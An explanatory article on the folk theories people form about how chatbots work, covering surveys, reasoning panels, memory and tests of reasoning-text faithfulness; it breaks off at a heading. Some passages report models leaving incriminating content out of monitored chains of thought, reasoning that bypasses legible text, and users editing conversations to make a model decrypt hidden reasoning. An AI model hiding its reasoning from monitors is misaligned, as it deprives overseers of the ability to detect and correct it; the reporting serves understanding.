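# Folk theories users build about AI internals from product interfaces

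## Folk theories, and what a chatbot shows its user

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a product built around a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue text. People who use one soon form views about what goes on inside it, such as that it looks up its answers in a database or that it knows when it is lying. Researchers call these views folk theories. Few users have read a technical account, so they infer much of what they believe from what the screen shows, such as a panel headed "Thinking" or words that appear one after another.

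A folk theory is an informal, often partial explanation that a person uses to make sense of a system and decide how to act towards it. Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that "folk" describes the kind of explanation, not the sophistication of whoever gives it, and that researchers and policymakers hold folk theories alongside their technical knowledge. Some of these theories began as careful arguments. "Stochastic parrots" was shorthand for a long critique of large models that covered their scale, their data and the harms of synthetic text. It became a folk theory when people dropped the critique and kept the phrase as a complete account of what a language model is. Lin finds the same overextension among people with the opposite view, who start from a model's real competence and conclude that it is becoming a mind.

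A mental model is the understanding of a system that a person uses to predict what it will do. It can come from a folk theory or from trial and error. Someone who holds the lookup theory, the belief that a chatbot retrieves stored answers from a database, may still predict quite well which questions it will get right, while someone who can correctly explain how it generates text may have no idea when to distrust it. A survey of how people think a chatbot works therefore measures something different from a task in which they predict what it will do next.

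In an early case from social media, *Reasoning about Invisible Algorithms in News Feeds* (2015), Motahhare Eslami and colleagues studied 40 Facebook users and found that more than half did not know that an algorithm chose which posts they saw. These people had noticed that some friends' posts never appeared, and they often assumed that the friend had decided to leave them out. This explanation worked as a mental model because it correctly predicted that the posts would stay missing, but it was wrong and led people to misjudge their friends. Participants probably attributed the missing posts to a person partly because the feed showed names and faces but gave no sign of the ranking.

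People also tend to think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). Their participants rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers, flush toilets and cylinder locks, then gave themselves lower ratings after writing out, step by step, how a device worked. General overconfidence does not explain the drop, because ratings held up much better for procedures and film plots. Participants also overestimated their understanding more when a device had many visible parts relative to hidden ones, as if they had mistaken what they could see on the device for something they knew about it. Applying this to chatbots is an analogy, but a chatbot that displays its "thinking" has gained a visible part, and on this account that could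 raise people's confidence whether or not it improves their understanding.

### From question to answer

Suppose a user asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. This example comes from *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on its Claude models.

The model receives the user's question as one line in a longer text, called the context, which the product assembles. The context usually opens with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the company that the user does not see. It also includes earlier messages and anything supplied by a search tool or an uploaded file.

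The model then works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. A sampling rule picks one, the software appends it to the text, and the model runs again. For a context $c$ and an output of $n$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the probability of the whole output is

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid c)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t \mid c,\,x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

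Each token depends on all the tokens before it and none after it. No step retrieves a finished reply, and Lin stresses that training does not leave behind a table of canned completions. The lookup theory is partly right about a product with web search, which does retrieve documents, but those documents become part of the context and the model then generates its answer in the usual way. The screen shows only one answer, which hides the fact that the model sampled it from a distribution and may answer the same question differently next time.

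A reasoning model generates text, called the reasoning text or chain of thought, before it generates the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that models learn to do this through reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others, and that this training teaches them to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. For the divisor question, the reasoning text might use Euclid's method. Dividing 1071 by 462 leaves 147, dividing 462 by 147 leaves 21, and 21 goes into 147 exactly, so the answer is 21.

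The reasoning tokens are the first $x$'s in the formula. Every token of the answer comes after them and depends on them, so the reasoning text is an input to the answer and can improve it. But it may not give the actual reasons for the answer. Researchers use the term faithfulness for the degree to which a stated explanation reflects what produced the answer. A model can write out Euclid's method but produce its answer another way. Anthropic reported in *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) that its models "very often make decisions based on factors that they don't explicitly discuss".

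Claude's users see a summary of this reasoning text, written by a different model. According to Anthropic's documentation, the model that answers the question never receives the summary. The summary therefore does not affect the answer, as the reasoning text does.

### What each visible element can reveal

The reasoning panel is the part of the screen that displays reasoning text, a summary of it, or just a label. A summary may misreport the reasoning text, which may itself misreport what produced the answer. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas. If so, a user can learn from the panel which approach the model wrote down and which facts it took the question to involve, and that is often enough to spot a misread question. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, offered VentureBeat a comparison with teaching. A teacher may solve a new problem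 after many false starts, then explain it in the way students will follow most easily. The explanation can be good and still be poor evidence of how the teacher solved the problem.

Anthropic's help page for the Claude app, *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*, describes the summary as useful for "verifying how Claude arrived at its conclusion". Yet Anthropic had warned in 2025 that it could not be sure the full reasoning text represented what was going on in the model, and a summary can hardly be better evidence than the text it condenses. A user who takes the panel for a record of what caused the answer has made an understandable mistake, since the help page more or less encourages that reading.

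Ordinary interface software produces the "thinking" label and its timer. They accurately show that the model is generating text before its answer, and for how long. When Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on mathematics questions, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of reasoning tokens, so each doubling of the tokens improved accuracy by a roughly similar amount. This is an average over many questions, however, and a long wait doesn't guarantee that any single answer is correct. The length of the wait also depends on an effort level that the user can set from a menu. A model can also reason without the app showing it. Anthropic's newer models return an empty reasoning section to outside developers by default, although the developers still pay for the hidden tokens. One app can therefore appear to think while another app running the same model does not.

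Streaming means showing an answer piece by piece as the model generates it. It is probably the most accurate cue on the screen, because the model does produce the answer in that order. Users can learn little else from it. A pause may come from a busy server as easily as from a hard question. A program that only looks up stored replies could also display them letter by letter, so streaming alone doesn't disprove the lookup theory. In the reasoning panel, the summarising model writes the streamed text, and its pace may not match that of the reasoning.

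The persona is the name, voice, manner and self-description through which a product presents a model. It comes partly from the system prompt and partly from training. Lin attributes the familiar assistant voice to defaults such as long, cautious system prompts and sampling settings that favour likely words, and regards neither as intrinsic to the model. Training can also give one model two voices. For example, Anthropic trained a character into Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers but did not apply that training to its reasoning text, and warned users that the reasoning would sound "more detached and less personal". The warmth of the answers was therefore evidence about the training rather than about a personality behind all the output.

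On Lin's account, the training that gives a chatbot its persona alters the same weights (the numbers that encode what the model learned) that hold its knowledge and skills, so it changes what the model does as well as how it sounds. The persona is therefore not a mask over a neutral core. When a chatbot writes "I think" or "I'm sorry", the user can learn something from the words about how its maker trained it to behave. But the same token-by-token process produces these words and the rest of the answer, and the first-person grammar adds no evidence of an inner state.

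The Claude app occasionally cuts short a summary of the model's reasoning and shows a notice that the rest of the thought process is not available. Anthropic says this happens when safety systems flag something in the reasoning as potentially harmful. A user could easily think the model is hiding something, when other software has withheld the text.

### From raw reasoning text to summaries

The companies have changed what they put in the panel, for different reasons. OpenAI hid the reasoning text from the start, with o1-preview in September 2024. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the company did this to protect the text from "supervision pressure". He argues that if training rewards only the outcome, it doesn't directly push a model to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning text, so researchers can read that text for warning signs. If users could read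 it too, the company would want it to be polite and on message and would end up training it to look good, and the model might then learn to leave the warning signs out. Pachocki's lesser reason is to prevent distillation, which means training another model on the outputs of a stronger one. He ranked these motives two years after the decision, and outsiders cannot easily check the ranking.

Anthropic, by contrast, launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 with the reasoning text "visible in raw form". It said that this made answers easier to check, and that contradictions between reasoning and answer had helped its researchers spot deception. In the same announcement, it worried about the text's faithfulness, and also that attackers could study the text to get around safeguards and that models might learn to hide thoughts they expected to be shown. It called the feature a research preview.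 With the Claude 4 models, in May 2025, it added a smaller model to condense long reasoning, but said that only about 5% of cases needed this, so most users still saw the original text.

As of late 2026, Anthropic's developer platform no longer returns the raw reasoning text under any display setting, and any reasoning it displays is a summary. Developers receive the full text only in encrypted form, which they send back so that the model can continue the conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* gives distillation as the reason for the encryption, and describes how people had edited earlier parts of a conversation to make Claude decrypt its reasoning and print it. On several models, a request to write out the internal reasoning in the answer may also be refused. A user who learned in early 2025 that the panel held the model's own words, and who has not read the developer documentation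 since, now has an outdated theory of the panel.

In 2025, Google replaced the raw reasoning text of Gemini 2.5 Pro with summaries. This angered developers who had used the text to find out why the model failed, and VentureBeat quotes one complaint of a "massive regression". Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, answered that the change was "purely cosmetic" and that very few people read the reasoning in the Gemini app anyway. That is fair in that the model's answers did not change, but readers lost the text that feeds into the answer and received a description of it instead. Google discloses this in its developer documentation, which defines thought summaries as "summarized versions of the model's raw thoughts". Developers can choose whether to request them.

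Kambhampati offered what he described as a cynical explanation for OpenAI's early secrecy, which is that people might have noticed how incoherent the raw text was. This is a guess about OpenAI. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that does show its reasoning text, produced 30 pages of what he calls "pseudo-English" on a simple planning problem. That observation supports part of Kilpatrick's case, since raw text of that length doesn't help most users.

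In late 2026, the three main products resemble one another. The Claude app shows a "Thinking" indicator with a timer and, above the answer, an expandable summary. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as all showing users what appears to be a summary in place of the text the model generated.

### Recurrent depth

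Around the start of September 2026, a further question arose about how much of its reasoning a model writes down at all. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI's forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, relied on a technique that would make less of its "thinking" visible. The technique is recurrent depth, and a model that uses it is called a looped transformer.

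An ordinary transformer, the standard design for language models, passes each token once through a stack of layers and then outputs the next token. A looped transformer sends the token through some of those layers several times before it outputs anything. Each loop passes the next one a list of numbers that nobody can read as language. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model that runs its 22 layers twice, so it does the computation of 44 layers while storing the weights of only 22.

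Accounts differ on what this does to the reasoning text. Kahn (2026) writes in Fortune, in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, that the loops replace written steps, so the final answer is the only natural language a looped model produces. Raschka disagrees, arguing that reusing layers adds computation before each token, exactly as extra layers would, and does not stop the model from writing reasoning text. A looped model may need fewer written steps, but so may a larger model. Raschka's account of the mechanism is more convincing, and Astra supports it, since OpenAI monitors the model's chain of thought and Astra must therefore still produce one.

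OpenAI's replies concerned the amount of looping. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes a post in which Pachocki put the depth of Astra's computation "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a 2023 model. Depth here is the number of operations that must run in sequence before the model outputs a token. Several experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, replied to Pachocki that even if OpenAI goes no further, "others might".

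OpenAI's launch document, *Safety overview* (2026), does not mention recurrent depth, but says that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information there. Three days later, Pachocki blamed several trends, including that models have become "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all". OpenAI thus confirms that the written reasoning has become a less reliable guide, but does not attribute the change to recurrent depth. The published evidence does not establish how much recurrent depth contributes.

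Every language model, looped or not, does work between one token and the next that never becomes text. Even the complete, unsummarised reasoning text would show a user only the part that the model wrote down, and that part accounts for less of the answer as models do more without writing. The reasoning panel doesn't show the proportion, so a short summary after a brief wait might mean that the question was easy, or that the model did most of the work without writing it down.

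## Surveys and group interviews on how people think chatbots work

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults what a chatbot is doing when it answers a question. They released the full data, which Punya Mishra, an education researcher at Arizona State University, analyzed in *How do people think AI works?* (2026). He found that 45% chose "looking up the exact answer in a database" (the lookup theory). Only 28% chose the correct option, that the chatbot guesses the next words from patterns it has learned. Another 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background writes each answer.

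Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing the correct option and 44% choosing lookup. The one-point difference from the whole sample is negligible, and a larger gap would probably have appeared if using chatbots taught people how they work. Users have little reason to drop the lookup theory, because retrieved and generated answers look alike on the screen. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *PatchLens* that a chat window presents a reply as finished text and hides the fact that the model runs again for every token. However, the survey compared different people at one point in time, so it can't show whether one person's theory changes with practice.

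Frequent users did answer correctly more often when the pollsters asked how AI systems learn to write, and so did graduates. Across the sample, 39% correctly answered that the systems read huge amounts of text. A third thought programmers had written down rules, and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions. Perhaps frequent users also read more about AI, and what they read deals more with training than with how a chatbot produces a reply.

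### What a multiple-choice answer can show

The four shares add up to 100%, so respondents apparently had no "don't know" option, and people with no theory had to pick an answer. Random guessing would give each option 25%. The 28% share for next-word guessing is within the survey's margin of error (3.2 points) of 25%, so on its own it is weak evidence that anyone knew the answer.

Random guessing cannot explain why lookup was so popular, however. People who pick at random spread evenly over the four options, and only 6% of respondents picked the hidden human, so at most 24% can have answered at random. That leaves at least 39% of the sample who preferred lookup for some reason. Others may have ruled out the hidden human and guessed among the remaining three options, but that would give each option about 31%, well short of lookup's 45%. The survey is good evidence that Americans find the lookup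 theory plausible, but weaker evidence that 45% of them held it before the pollsters offered it. The wording may also have made lookup more appealing, since "guessing" is an unflattering word for a product that is often right.

Far fewer people volunteer the theory in their own words. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, collected 11,790 metaphors from US adults between May 2023 and August 2024 by asking for the best metaphor for how AI works. About 9% compared AI to a search engine and 5% to a library or encyclopedia, as in "a librarian that can recite information about every book on the shelves". Brains and tools each accounted for 10%. Search-engine metaphors became less common over the period, while the share that made AI human-like rose by 34%.

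These results don't contradict the Searchlight survey. Someone who calls AI an assistant may well believe that the assistant looks things up. Cheng and colleagues also asked about AI in general rather than chatbots, and told participants not to worry about accuracy. People asked for a metaphor give what comes to mind first, whereas a multiple-choice question shows which mechanism they will accept. The 14% is therefore better read as a low estimate of how many people think in terms of retrieval and the 45% as a high one, and it would be wrong to average them.

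Mishra worries that people who think a chatbot looks up verified facts will trust it too much. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that the link is so direct. In its October 2025 survey of 2,519 US adults, 74% agreed that an AI's answer might be wrong even when it sounds definitive, 68% rejected the statement that an AI connected to the internet will never make things up, and only 18% agreed that a well-written prompt always gets the truth. If both surveys represent the same public, 45% of Americans would choose lookup and 74% would think answers might be wrong, so at least 19% would do both. They may picture a database with mistakes in it.

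Some evidence supports Mishra's view. *GenAI-101*, a survey of 568 undergraduates, found that students often overestimated what chatbots can do, and that those who knew more about how generative AI works estimated more accurately. This is a correlation, and students more interested in the subject might do better on both measures.

In the Searchlight survey, 51% understood the word "hallucination" as applied to AI, while 21% thought it meant that the AI "creates images in its mind" and 18% that too many questions had overwhelmed it. Mishra also concludes from this result that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up, but people can know that without knowing the term. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, only 40% said they knew what people mean by AI hallucinating, yet 66% knew that AI may give a wrong answer to a factual question. The Searchlight question therefore probably understates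 how many people expect errors.

### When the chatbot does search

The Searchlight question named no product, and many chatbots can now search the web. A respondent with such a chatbot in mind was partly right, but the chatbot's answer can still differ from the documents its search found.

Links under a chatbot's answer are good evidence that a search took place, but users often also take them as evidence for what the answer says. For *Where Information Comes From*, the research organisation CNTI interviewed people in the United States and India who use chatbots at least weekly and follow the news. Most treated the presence of linked sources as proof that the answer was accurate, and few checked the sources every time. One American felt no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to". An Indian interviewee called chatbots "nothing but a library". Many assumed that the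 chatbot had "read" and "understood" the pages it linked to.

Showing users more of how an AI search works may not help them understand it much. Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search*, gave 16 regular users of AI search four tasks on four interfaces, all of which retrieved documents. The simplest showed only the answer. The others added, one at a time, the sources, the query the system had sent, and a line stating whether the answer was in the source documents. Most participants' mental models were too abstract to explain any particular search, and some described the system's information as both a loose mass of text and a structured database. The added details lowered satisfaction and made the system easier to interpret only for people whose mental models were already fairly complete. The participants came from the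 researchers' networks, and nearly all who gave their education had a master's degree, so the general public would probably find the details no easier to use.

The lookup theory is less accurate when the chatbot cannot search. For *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), O'Brien, Alves and colleagues read 500 Python programming conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024. The chatbot could not access the web, open files or run code, but some users wrote as if it could. The researchers call these potential misconceptions because a user who pastes in a web link may only be testing what happens.

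O'Brien and colleagues also review earlier studies. In one, students' most common mental model of tools like ChatGPT was information retrieval. In another, programmers described ChatGPT as running Google searches when, according to the logs, web search was off. People who think a chatbot looks up its answers should expect the same question to return the same answer, and students were "alarmed" when the same prompt produced different programs. Asking the same question twice can therefore give people visible evidence against the lookup theory, which ordinary use rarely does.

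Users can easily make these mistakes because similar chat windows can have quite different abilities behind them. The chatbot's own words can also cause them. One of the researchers recalled a user whose chatbot had said a task would take several weeks. The user reasonably concluded that the system kept working between messages and came back weeks later to ask about progress.

### How groups of users build an explanation

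Surveys record which explanation people choose, but group discussion can reveal how they arrived at it. Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, analysed focus groups of laypeople talking about generative AI chatbots. The participants had folk theories about how a chatbot works and where its knowledge comes from, what characteristics it has, and what users can expect of it. The Searchlight questions about mechanism cover only some of these topics.

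Li and colleagues found that people built these theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from using chatbots, and comparing chatbots to familiar objects. The theories shaped how participants used the chatbots. Focus groups are not suited to measuring how common a theory is, and participants hear one another's explanations, but the other studies contain examples of people forming theories in all three ways.

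Terms mislead people who take them in their everyday sense, such as the 21% who thought a hallucinating AI has images in its mind. "Machine learning" could similarly suggest that a system learns from each conversation. CNTI found that interviewees lacked words for what a chatbot does and fell back on "reading" and "thinking". These verbs were plainly shorthand for some interviewees but seemed to add to others' confusion, so the verb alone is poor evidence of what a speaker believes.

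People probably hold the lookup theory both because they use chatbots to find information and because they compare them to search engines. Guskin and Schreier (2026), in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, report Pew Research Center findings that 49% of US adults had used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024. Searching for information was the most common use, at 42% of users. Someone who asks a chatbot the questions they used to type into Google can assume that it works the same way, and the answers rarely give them reason to think otherwise. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) found that people also form folk theories about manipulation, and attribute motives to both the chatbot and its designers.

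### Drawings of where the data goes

For *Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people in the United States to start booking a New York hotel through Gemini (still called Bard in most of the interviews) and ChatGPT. Participants then drew where they thought their information had gone.

The researchers sorted participants' views of Gemini into four mental models. Four participants saw the chatbot as a key player that collects their details, passes them to Google and helps complete the booking. Four saw it as only a medium through which Google receives the details and does the work. Another four treated Gemini and Google as one entity. The remaining nine left Google out and saw Gemini as an agent that deals directly with the hotel service. One participant drew arrows from Gemini to Google and to a box with a question mark, which he called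 the "black box".

For ChatGPT, all 21 participants described an agent that passes their details to the travel company Expedia, and none included OpenAI. This is a serious omission, since OpenAI runs ChatGPT and receives what users type into it. Participants also trusted the ChatGPT arrangement more and had fewer concerns about it, perhaps because they didn't picture OpenAI receiving their data.

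Because the same people used both chatbots, differences between participants cannot explain the contrast. The products' presentation is a likely cause, because Google's name also appeared on the hotel service. But participants already had opinions about Google, and one refused to give Gemini payment details because of the company's privacy record. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that reputation influenced the mental models. Participants also stopped before the final booking step and saw a screenshot of a successful confirmation, so they had to imagine the end of the process.

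### Accounts of memory

Chatbot memory is harder to picture because "memory" can mean several things. Lin distinguishes information stored in the model's weights during training from text in the context. The weights stay fixed during use, and the model can use the text only while it remains in the context. Products may also store information outside the model, such as notes about a user, and insert it into later conversations.

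Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China about ChatGPT's memory and heard four kinds of answer. Some thought memory lasts only for a single chat. Others thought their conversations become part of the training data, and one feared that this happened "from the very beginning". Participants with technical experience more often said the system actively processes conversations, either accumulating text or picking out important points and saving them separately. Many said they didn't know, and one participant who did AI research had never used the feature.

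Each of these explanations fits some part of a real product. The single-chat account describes the context well, and it supports some users' sensible tactic of starting a new chat when the model gets stuck on a flawed instruction. The belief that important points are saved in a separate place is close to how ChatGPT's saved memories work. Users who believed that their chats train the model were wrong about the conversation in progress, because the weights don't change, but Lin notes that companies may reuse logs in future training. People go wrong mainly when they assume that one kind of memory is the only kind. For example, a user who knows only about the context may not realise that a detail from last month's chat can reappear in a new one.

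One participant speculated that users could direct the process by telling the model to remember something. They can, but ChatGPT saves most memories without being told to. In the data behind *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), it initiated 96% of memory entries without a detectable command from the user, and *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports a similar figure, 95% of 7,051 updates. OpenAI's documentation disclosed that ChatGPT might save useful details without users asking, but its help page also told them "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers", which on its own gives the wrong idea of who usually decides what to save.

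### The six misconceptions

Lin's taxonomy lists six misconceptions about language models, each with some truth in it. Lin drew them from scientific, public and institutional debate and collected no new data on users, so a useful check is how many of them appear in the studies above.

| Lin's misconception | What is true in it | Nearest belief among users | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models are just autocomplete | Training teaches them to predict the next token | Next-word guessing, if taken as the whole story (Mishra) | Experts' vocabulary and media |
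| Models give the average of the internet | Training captures common patterns in text | Many sources add up to a neutral truth (CNTI) | Linked sources and analogy |
| Models just memorise their training data | They sometimes reproduce passages word for word | The lookup theory (Mishra) | Interface and analogy with search |
| Models remember everything, or nothing | Weights stay fixed, but products can store data | Memory as one chat, or as training (Zhang and colleagues) | Separate chats, and the words "memory" and "learning" |
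| Fine-tuning is a removable filter | Products may also have separate filters | None in these studies | Technical debate |
| Models think like humans, or understand nothing | They perform many tasks without human-like minds | AI as a brain (Cheng and colleagues) | Persona, vocabulary and science fiction |

The origins in the last column are mostly inferences, because only two of the studies varied what people saw. Wang and colleagues compared two products, and Degachi and colleagues compared four interfaces.

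The lookup theory only loosely matches the misconception about memorised data. Lin discusses people who assume that any output is copied text, whereas a Searchlight respondent who chose "the exact answer in a database" may have imagined a store of checked facts. Someone who thinks the text is copied will worry about plagiarism, as did the 0.5% of Cheng and colleagues' participants who called AI a thief, while someone who thinks the answer comes from checked facts is more likely to trust it.

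Searchlight's correct answer can become a misconception if people take it as a complete explanation, as they did with "stochastic parrots". A multiple-choice item can't show which respondents take it that way. CNTI treats it that way when it corrects its interviewees by stating that chatbots work from "patterns and algorithms — not based on reasoning". Lin credits current models with multistep reasoning in bounded domains, and knowing how a system produces text isn't enough to tell what it can do.

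Lin's taxonomy has no obvious place for the beliefs that a chatbot follows a prewritten script, that a hidden human writes its replies, or that it follows rules written by programmers, though these would be reasonable explanations of other software. O'Brien and colleagues point out that some rule-based chatbots look just like those that run on language models. In Mishra's analysis, older people were more likely to think that programmers wrote the rules, perhaps because they had used more rule-based software. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 42% agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", and 33% disagreed. People who argue about language models in print seldom hold such views, which may be why Lin omits them.

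Belief in a human-like mind is harder to trace to a single origin. In Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions*, a September 2025 survey of 353 Americans, 37% said that their main AI assistant probably or definitely has intentions, 47% said that it does not, and 16% were unsure. Science fiction may contribute, since 8% of the metaphors that Cheng and colleagues collected were robots, some of them explicitly the Terminator. But Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that when Americans thought of AI, chatbots most often came to mind first, while about one in ten people mentioned robots and science fiction. A chatbot's persona therefore has more opportunity than a film robot to shape what many people believe about machine minds.

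## Tests of whether readers understand a model's reasoning text

A reasoning panel can lead users to believe that its text shows what the model really thinks, which is a more specific belief than the lookup theory. Users expressed this belief in 2025, when Google replaced Gemini's raw reasoning text with summaries in AI Studio, its workspace for developers. In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user complained of no longer seeing "what it truly thinks", without the flattery in the final answer. Another called Gemini "brutally honest in its thoughts" and had relied on sentences in which the model wrote that the user was clearly wrong but that it would stay polite and offer praise.

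Other people in the thread read the raw text for more practical reasons, to catch a misread prompt, to check that the model was following their standing instructions, or to decide which parts of a long conversation to delete. These uses don't require the text to be fully faithful, whereas reading it as the model's real opinion, hidden behind a polite answer, depends much more on its faithfulness.

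Few people may read the text closely enough to form either view. VentureBeat reported that Kilpatrick said much the same about the Gemini app, but he gave no figure and had an interest in playing down the loss. If he was right, most Gemini users got their ideas about its reasoning from the "thinking" label and the presence of a panel, and research on how people read the text applies only to a minority of them.

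### Deleting one sentence at a time

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences in a reasoning text affected later ones. They regard this ability as a minimum requirement, since a reader who gets these connections wrong can't use the text to work out how the model reached its answer.

They had two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, write reasoning text for 15 grade-school maths problems, and split the text into sentences. They then picked a later sentence as the target, deleted one earlier sentence, kept everything else before the target, and had the model write the target again. If the new sentence differed in meaning from the original, they counted the deleted sentence as a cause of the target. For a question $q$ and sentences $s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}$, let $M$ be the sentence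 the model writes next. Sentence $s_c$ is a cause of the target $s_t$ when

$$M(q, s_1,\dots,s_{t-1}) \not\approx M(q, s_1,\dots,s_{c-1},s_{c+1},\dots,s_{t-1}),$$

where $\not\approx$ means "differs in meaning from". Another language model rated the similarity of the two sentences from 0 to 10. The researchers counted ratings of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and left out everything in between. They never deleted the sentence just before the target, because the model would simply have written it again.

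Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions. Each question showed the reasoning text up to the target and marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which was a cause of the target. Participants also saw how the target would have begun without that sentence. The best scorers earned a bonus.

In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to find the weekly total (540 metres). The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The four options were:

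- A: "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?"
- B: a sentence restating the problem, including the 60 metres
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: "First, let's understand the components here."

The correct answer is C, because deleting it changed the target. Without C, the model began "So first, maybe I should find". Option B looks right because it contains the number that the target repeats, but the target stayed the same when B was deleted.

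Participants chose correctly 29.0% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. People with a background in science or technology did no better than others, nor did frequent users of AI, and spending longer on a question didn't help.

They were not guessing, however, since at least half of them chose the same sentence on 25 of the 50 questions. The paper's abstract gives the accuracy of these majority choices as 42%, while the main text gives 40%. The correct figure must be 40%, or 10 out of 25, because 42% would require 10.5 correct answers. This is weak evidence that the majority did better than chance, since random guessing would get 10 or more right about 7% of the time.

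The 29% is also an average of two quite different scores, 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's text and 20.9% on Qwen's. A score below 25% means something in Qwen's text regularly led readers to choose the wrong sentence, which is a different problem from finding no pattern. The researchers did not establish why the two models differed.

### What a changed sentence can show

The deletion test identifies sentences the model needed, which may differ from the sentences whose information it used. When the researchers deleted option B, the question still gave the length of each sprint, so the model could take the 60 metres from there. A reader who picked B was wrong about the effect of deleting it, but may have been right that the model was restating the problem. The scoring was fair because the instructions explained the deletion rule, but people who read a reasoning panel rarely ask what would happen if one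 sentence were missing.

A change to the next sentence may also leave the answer unchanged. In a problem about dance classes, DeepSeek-R1 wrote "Let me calculate 25% of 16", observed that 25% is a quarter, and continued "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4." When the first of these sentences was deleted, the model started to multiply 16 by 0.25 instead, which also gives 4. Most participants got this question right, but they had identified a cause of the method, not of the result. Levy and colleagues regenerated only the target sentence, so they did not measure which parts of the text the final answer depended on.

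The models also ran in a deterministic mode, which always picks the most likely next token, so only the deletion could change the output. But this mode can make a tiny effect look large. If two continuations are almost equally likely, deleting a filler phrase may switch the output from one to the other. Consumer chatbots usually sample tokens, so they might produce either continuation from the same text. Comparing the probabilities of the original sentence with and without the deletion would distinguish strong effects from near ties.

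In one of the stranger results, DeepSeek-R1 worked out the price of 16 glasses and then wrote "Wait, is that right?" Most participants traced this question to a calculation of the discounted price, but the test traced it to the opening words, "Okay, let's see". Without those words, the model went straight on to state the total. A chatty opening may make a chatty self-check more likely later, or the model may have been almost equally likely to ask the question or state the total. In either case, a reader who took the question as a sign of doubt about the discounted price would have misread it.

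The problems were easy, and both models solved all of them. Capable models can probably do such sums with little or no written reasoning, so a given sentence in the text may contribute little to the answer. On harder problems, the model has to use the text to carry intermediate results from one step to the next, and readers might follow those more easily. Levy and colleagues expect the same difficulties in other domains but have not tested this. Their experiment is good evidence that readers misjudge which sentence led to the next one in simple arithmetic. It is weaker evidence on whether a developer can spot a misread prompt.

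### Useful text that explains little

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) uses an analogy to show how reasoning text can improve an answer without explaining it. A person must solve a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory of it every ten seconds, and can add only one word before each reset. The words on the board allow the work to continue, but they leave out whatever the person calculated mentally, and some may be abbreviations that only this person understands. A language model likewise starts each new token with only the text so far.

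Their mathematical example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number depends on all the earlier ones, so that

$$42 = 1\times14 + 1\times5 + 2\times2 + 5\times1 + 14\times1.$$

A program that writes out the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 needs the earlier numbers to calculate 42, but a reader who sees only the list doesn't learn the rule. The program could also add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 again before using it. The list would then read 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, which would be just as useful to the program but would mislead readers.

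Reasoning text can be useful without being a readable explanation, but that does not show that language models actually use private codes. Levy and colleagues cite, among other evidence, models that still answered correctly after researchers trained them to produce irrelevant reasoning text. Such training shows what is possible, but a commercial model may behave differently. Levy and colleagues' flat statement that reasoning tokens are not a faithful explanation is too strong, because how much the text leaves out varies a good deal between models.

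Readers don't find raw reasoning text especially clear. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), each participant saw and rated one kind of text. DeepSeek R1's raw reasoning text received the lowest ratings for predictability, comprehensibility, interpretability and faithfulness, and summaries of it were rated higher. Participants couldn't see what produced the answer, so their faithfulness ratings are only impressions, and a summary may seem more faithful simply because it reads well.

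### Planted hints

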